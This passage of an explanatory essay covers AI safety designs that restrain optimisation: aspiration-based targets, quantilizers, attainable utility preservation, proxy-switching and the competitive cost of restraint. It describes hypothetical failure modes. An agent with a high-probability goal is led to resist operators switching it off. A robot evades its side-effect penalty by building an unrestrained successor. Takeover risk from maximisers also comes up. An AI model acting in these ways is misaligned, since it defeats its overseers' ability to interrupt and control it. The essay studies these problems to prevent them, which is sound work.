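An agent that meets its target on average can still cause terrible results. *Aspiration-based designs 2* describes an agent that has to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could toss a coin to cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with the coin weighted so that the average temperature was exactly right. The step-by-step method is meant to avoid such extremes by choosing intermediate actions, but the guarantee covers only the average.

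A temperature range also leaves out everything else people care about. The system has no reason to push them to their minimum, as a maximiser might, but it has no reason to protect them either. Picking at random from all the ways to reach the range helps only if dangerous ones are rare. A quantilizer's base distribution gives some assurance of that, unlike a list of everything physically possible.

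The way people state the range can also give the system a reason to resist them. Suppose operators have a 1% chance of switching a system off before it delivers any apples. If it has to deliver 99 apples on average, it can aim for 100 whenever it isn't switched off. But if it has to deliver the apples with a probability of at least 99.9%, it can succeed only by making the operators less likely to switch it off. Dima and colleagues allow goals stated as minimum probabilities, so whoever sets them has to make them low enough to leave room for interruptions.

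Dima and colleagues recommend using the freedom inside the range to choose safer actions. A system could prefer actions with predictable results, or stay close to a default way of behaving. It could also avoid what they call *disordering potential*, meaning situations in which it could make the world very unpredictable, whether by failure or by choice. They recommend making safer actions more likely while keeping some randomness, rather than completely minimising unpredictability, deviation from the default or disordering potential, because a flawed measure of safety is also a proxy.

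### Penalising changes in what a system could do

Designers can also add a penalty for side effects to an ordinary score. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an action for changing how well the system could pursue a set of other goals. In its simplest form,

adjusted reward = reward − λ × average of |attainable after the action − attainable after doing nothing|

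Here "attainable" is the most the system could expect to achieve on one of the other goals, and the average covers all of them. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can earn 1 point by taking a short route that breaks a vase, or 0.9 by going round it. The robot also has two other goals, keeping the vase whole and reaching the window, and could score 10 on either after doing nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the vase score to 0 and leaves the window score at 10, an average change of 5. The longer route is then better for any λ above 0.02. The formula uses absolute values, so gains count as well as losses, and seizing control of the building also brings a penalty if it would raise both scores. The other goals don't have to match what people want, because a large change to the world usually affects what the system could achieve on many goals.

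The main failure, which Armstrong pointed out, is that the penalty measures only the system's own abilities. The robot could build a second robot to pursue its main goal without restraint. The second robot could then hold the first one back just enough to keep its abilities where they would have been if it had done nothing. Once the second robot was built, the penalty would be close to zero, however much that robot changed the world. The robot in the chalk circle could escape the same way.

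### Neth's ways to avoid proxy failure

Neth considers three responses to the problem that optimising a fixed proxy eventually does harm, and finds serious difficulties with each.

One approach is to avoid writing a proxy and require only that the system's preferences obey the axioms of decision theory. For example, a system that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Any preferences that obey the axioms amount to maximising some utility function. But Neth points out that a system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone, because the axioms require consistency, not good aims.

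Another approach is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can lead to the best achievable state if the proxy always includes the features where a small increase in resources adds the most and the least true value, and the other features stay fixed. The system then moves resources from the features where they add the least value to those where they add the most. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

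His third suggestion, "chill optimization", requires much less, because people need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. They optimize the best proxy they have, stop when they notice things getting worse, and then try to build a better proxy.

This works very well in his example of happiness and beauty. If both start at 3 and the system raises happiness, true value climbs from 6 to 6.58 and then starts to fall. If people stop there and switch to a proxy for beauty, true value rises to 6.64, the highest possible. But if they don't notice the first fall until happiness has reached 4.2, beauty has dropped to 0.7 and true value to 4.9, well below the initial 6.

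Neth accepts that the method may not reach the best state, and that true value could fall from the start. The effects of optimisation may also take time to appear, or something unrelated, such as a natural disaster, may hide them. People also have to be able to switch the system off, which he considers more tractable than finding a perfect proxy for every situation.

### The price of restraint

All these designs give up some of what a maximiser could achieve. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a system that samples one action from a good person's behaviour is very unlikely to take over the world, but just as unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. The cap on disasters applies equally to discoveries, as the limit on chi-squared divergence did. Starting from the behaviour of an exceptionally capable person would help with such problems, but it could also make dangerous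 actions more likely.

How much people lose depends on how the proxy scores vary. The next table gives the average score in standard deviations above ordinary behaviour, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Fraction q | Average score | Largest possible increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001% | 4.95 | 1,000,000 times |

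Going from the top 1% to the top 0.0001% less than doubles the score but allows 10,000 times as much extra risk. Restraint reduces performance little in scheduling maintenance or drafting contracts, where the best result may be only slightly better than a good one. It reduces performance far more in research or financial trading, where one exceptional result can be worth more than all the others together. Developers would also be most tempted to reduce q in those fields.

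As with Cohen's remedies, a company that used only restrained systems could fall behind competitors that built maximisers, and its restraint wouldn't stop the competitors' systems from doing harm. This is a strong objection to relying on these designs alone, although it applies to almost any safety measure that puts its users at a disadvantage. The objection is weaker where buyers value predictability or only want a task done adequately, as with the apples.

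Rules requiring restraint would be hard to enforce. A developer could change q from 1% to 0.0001% by editing one number, and outsiders might not notice. The basic aspiration-based method must calculate the highest achievable result to determine which targets are possible, so its developers already have the plan that a maximiser would follow.
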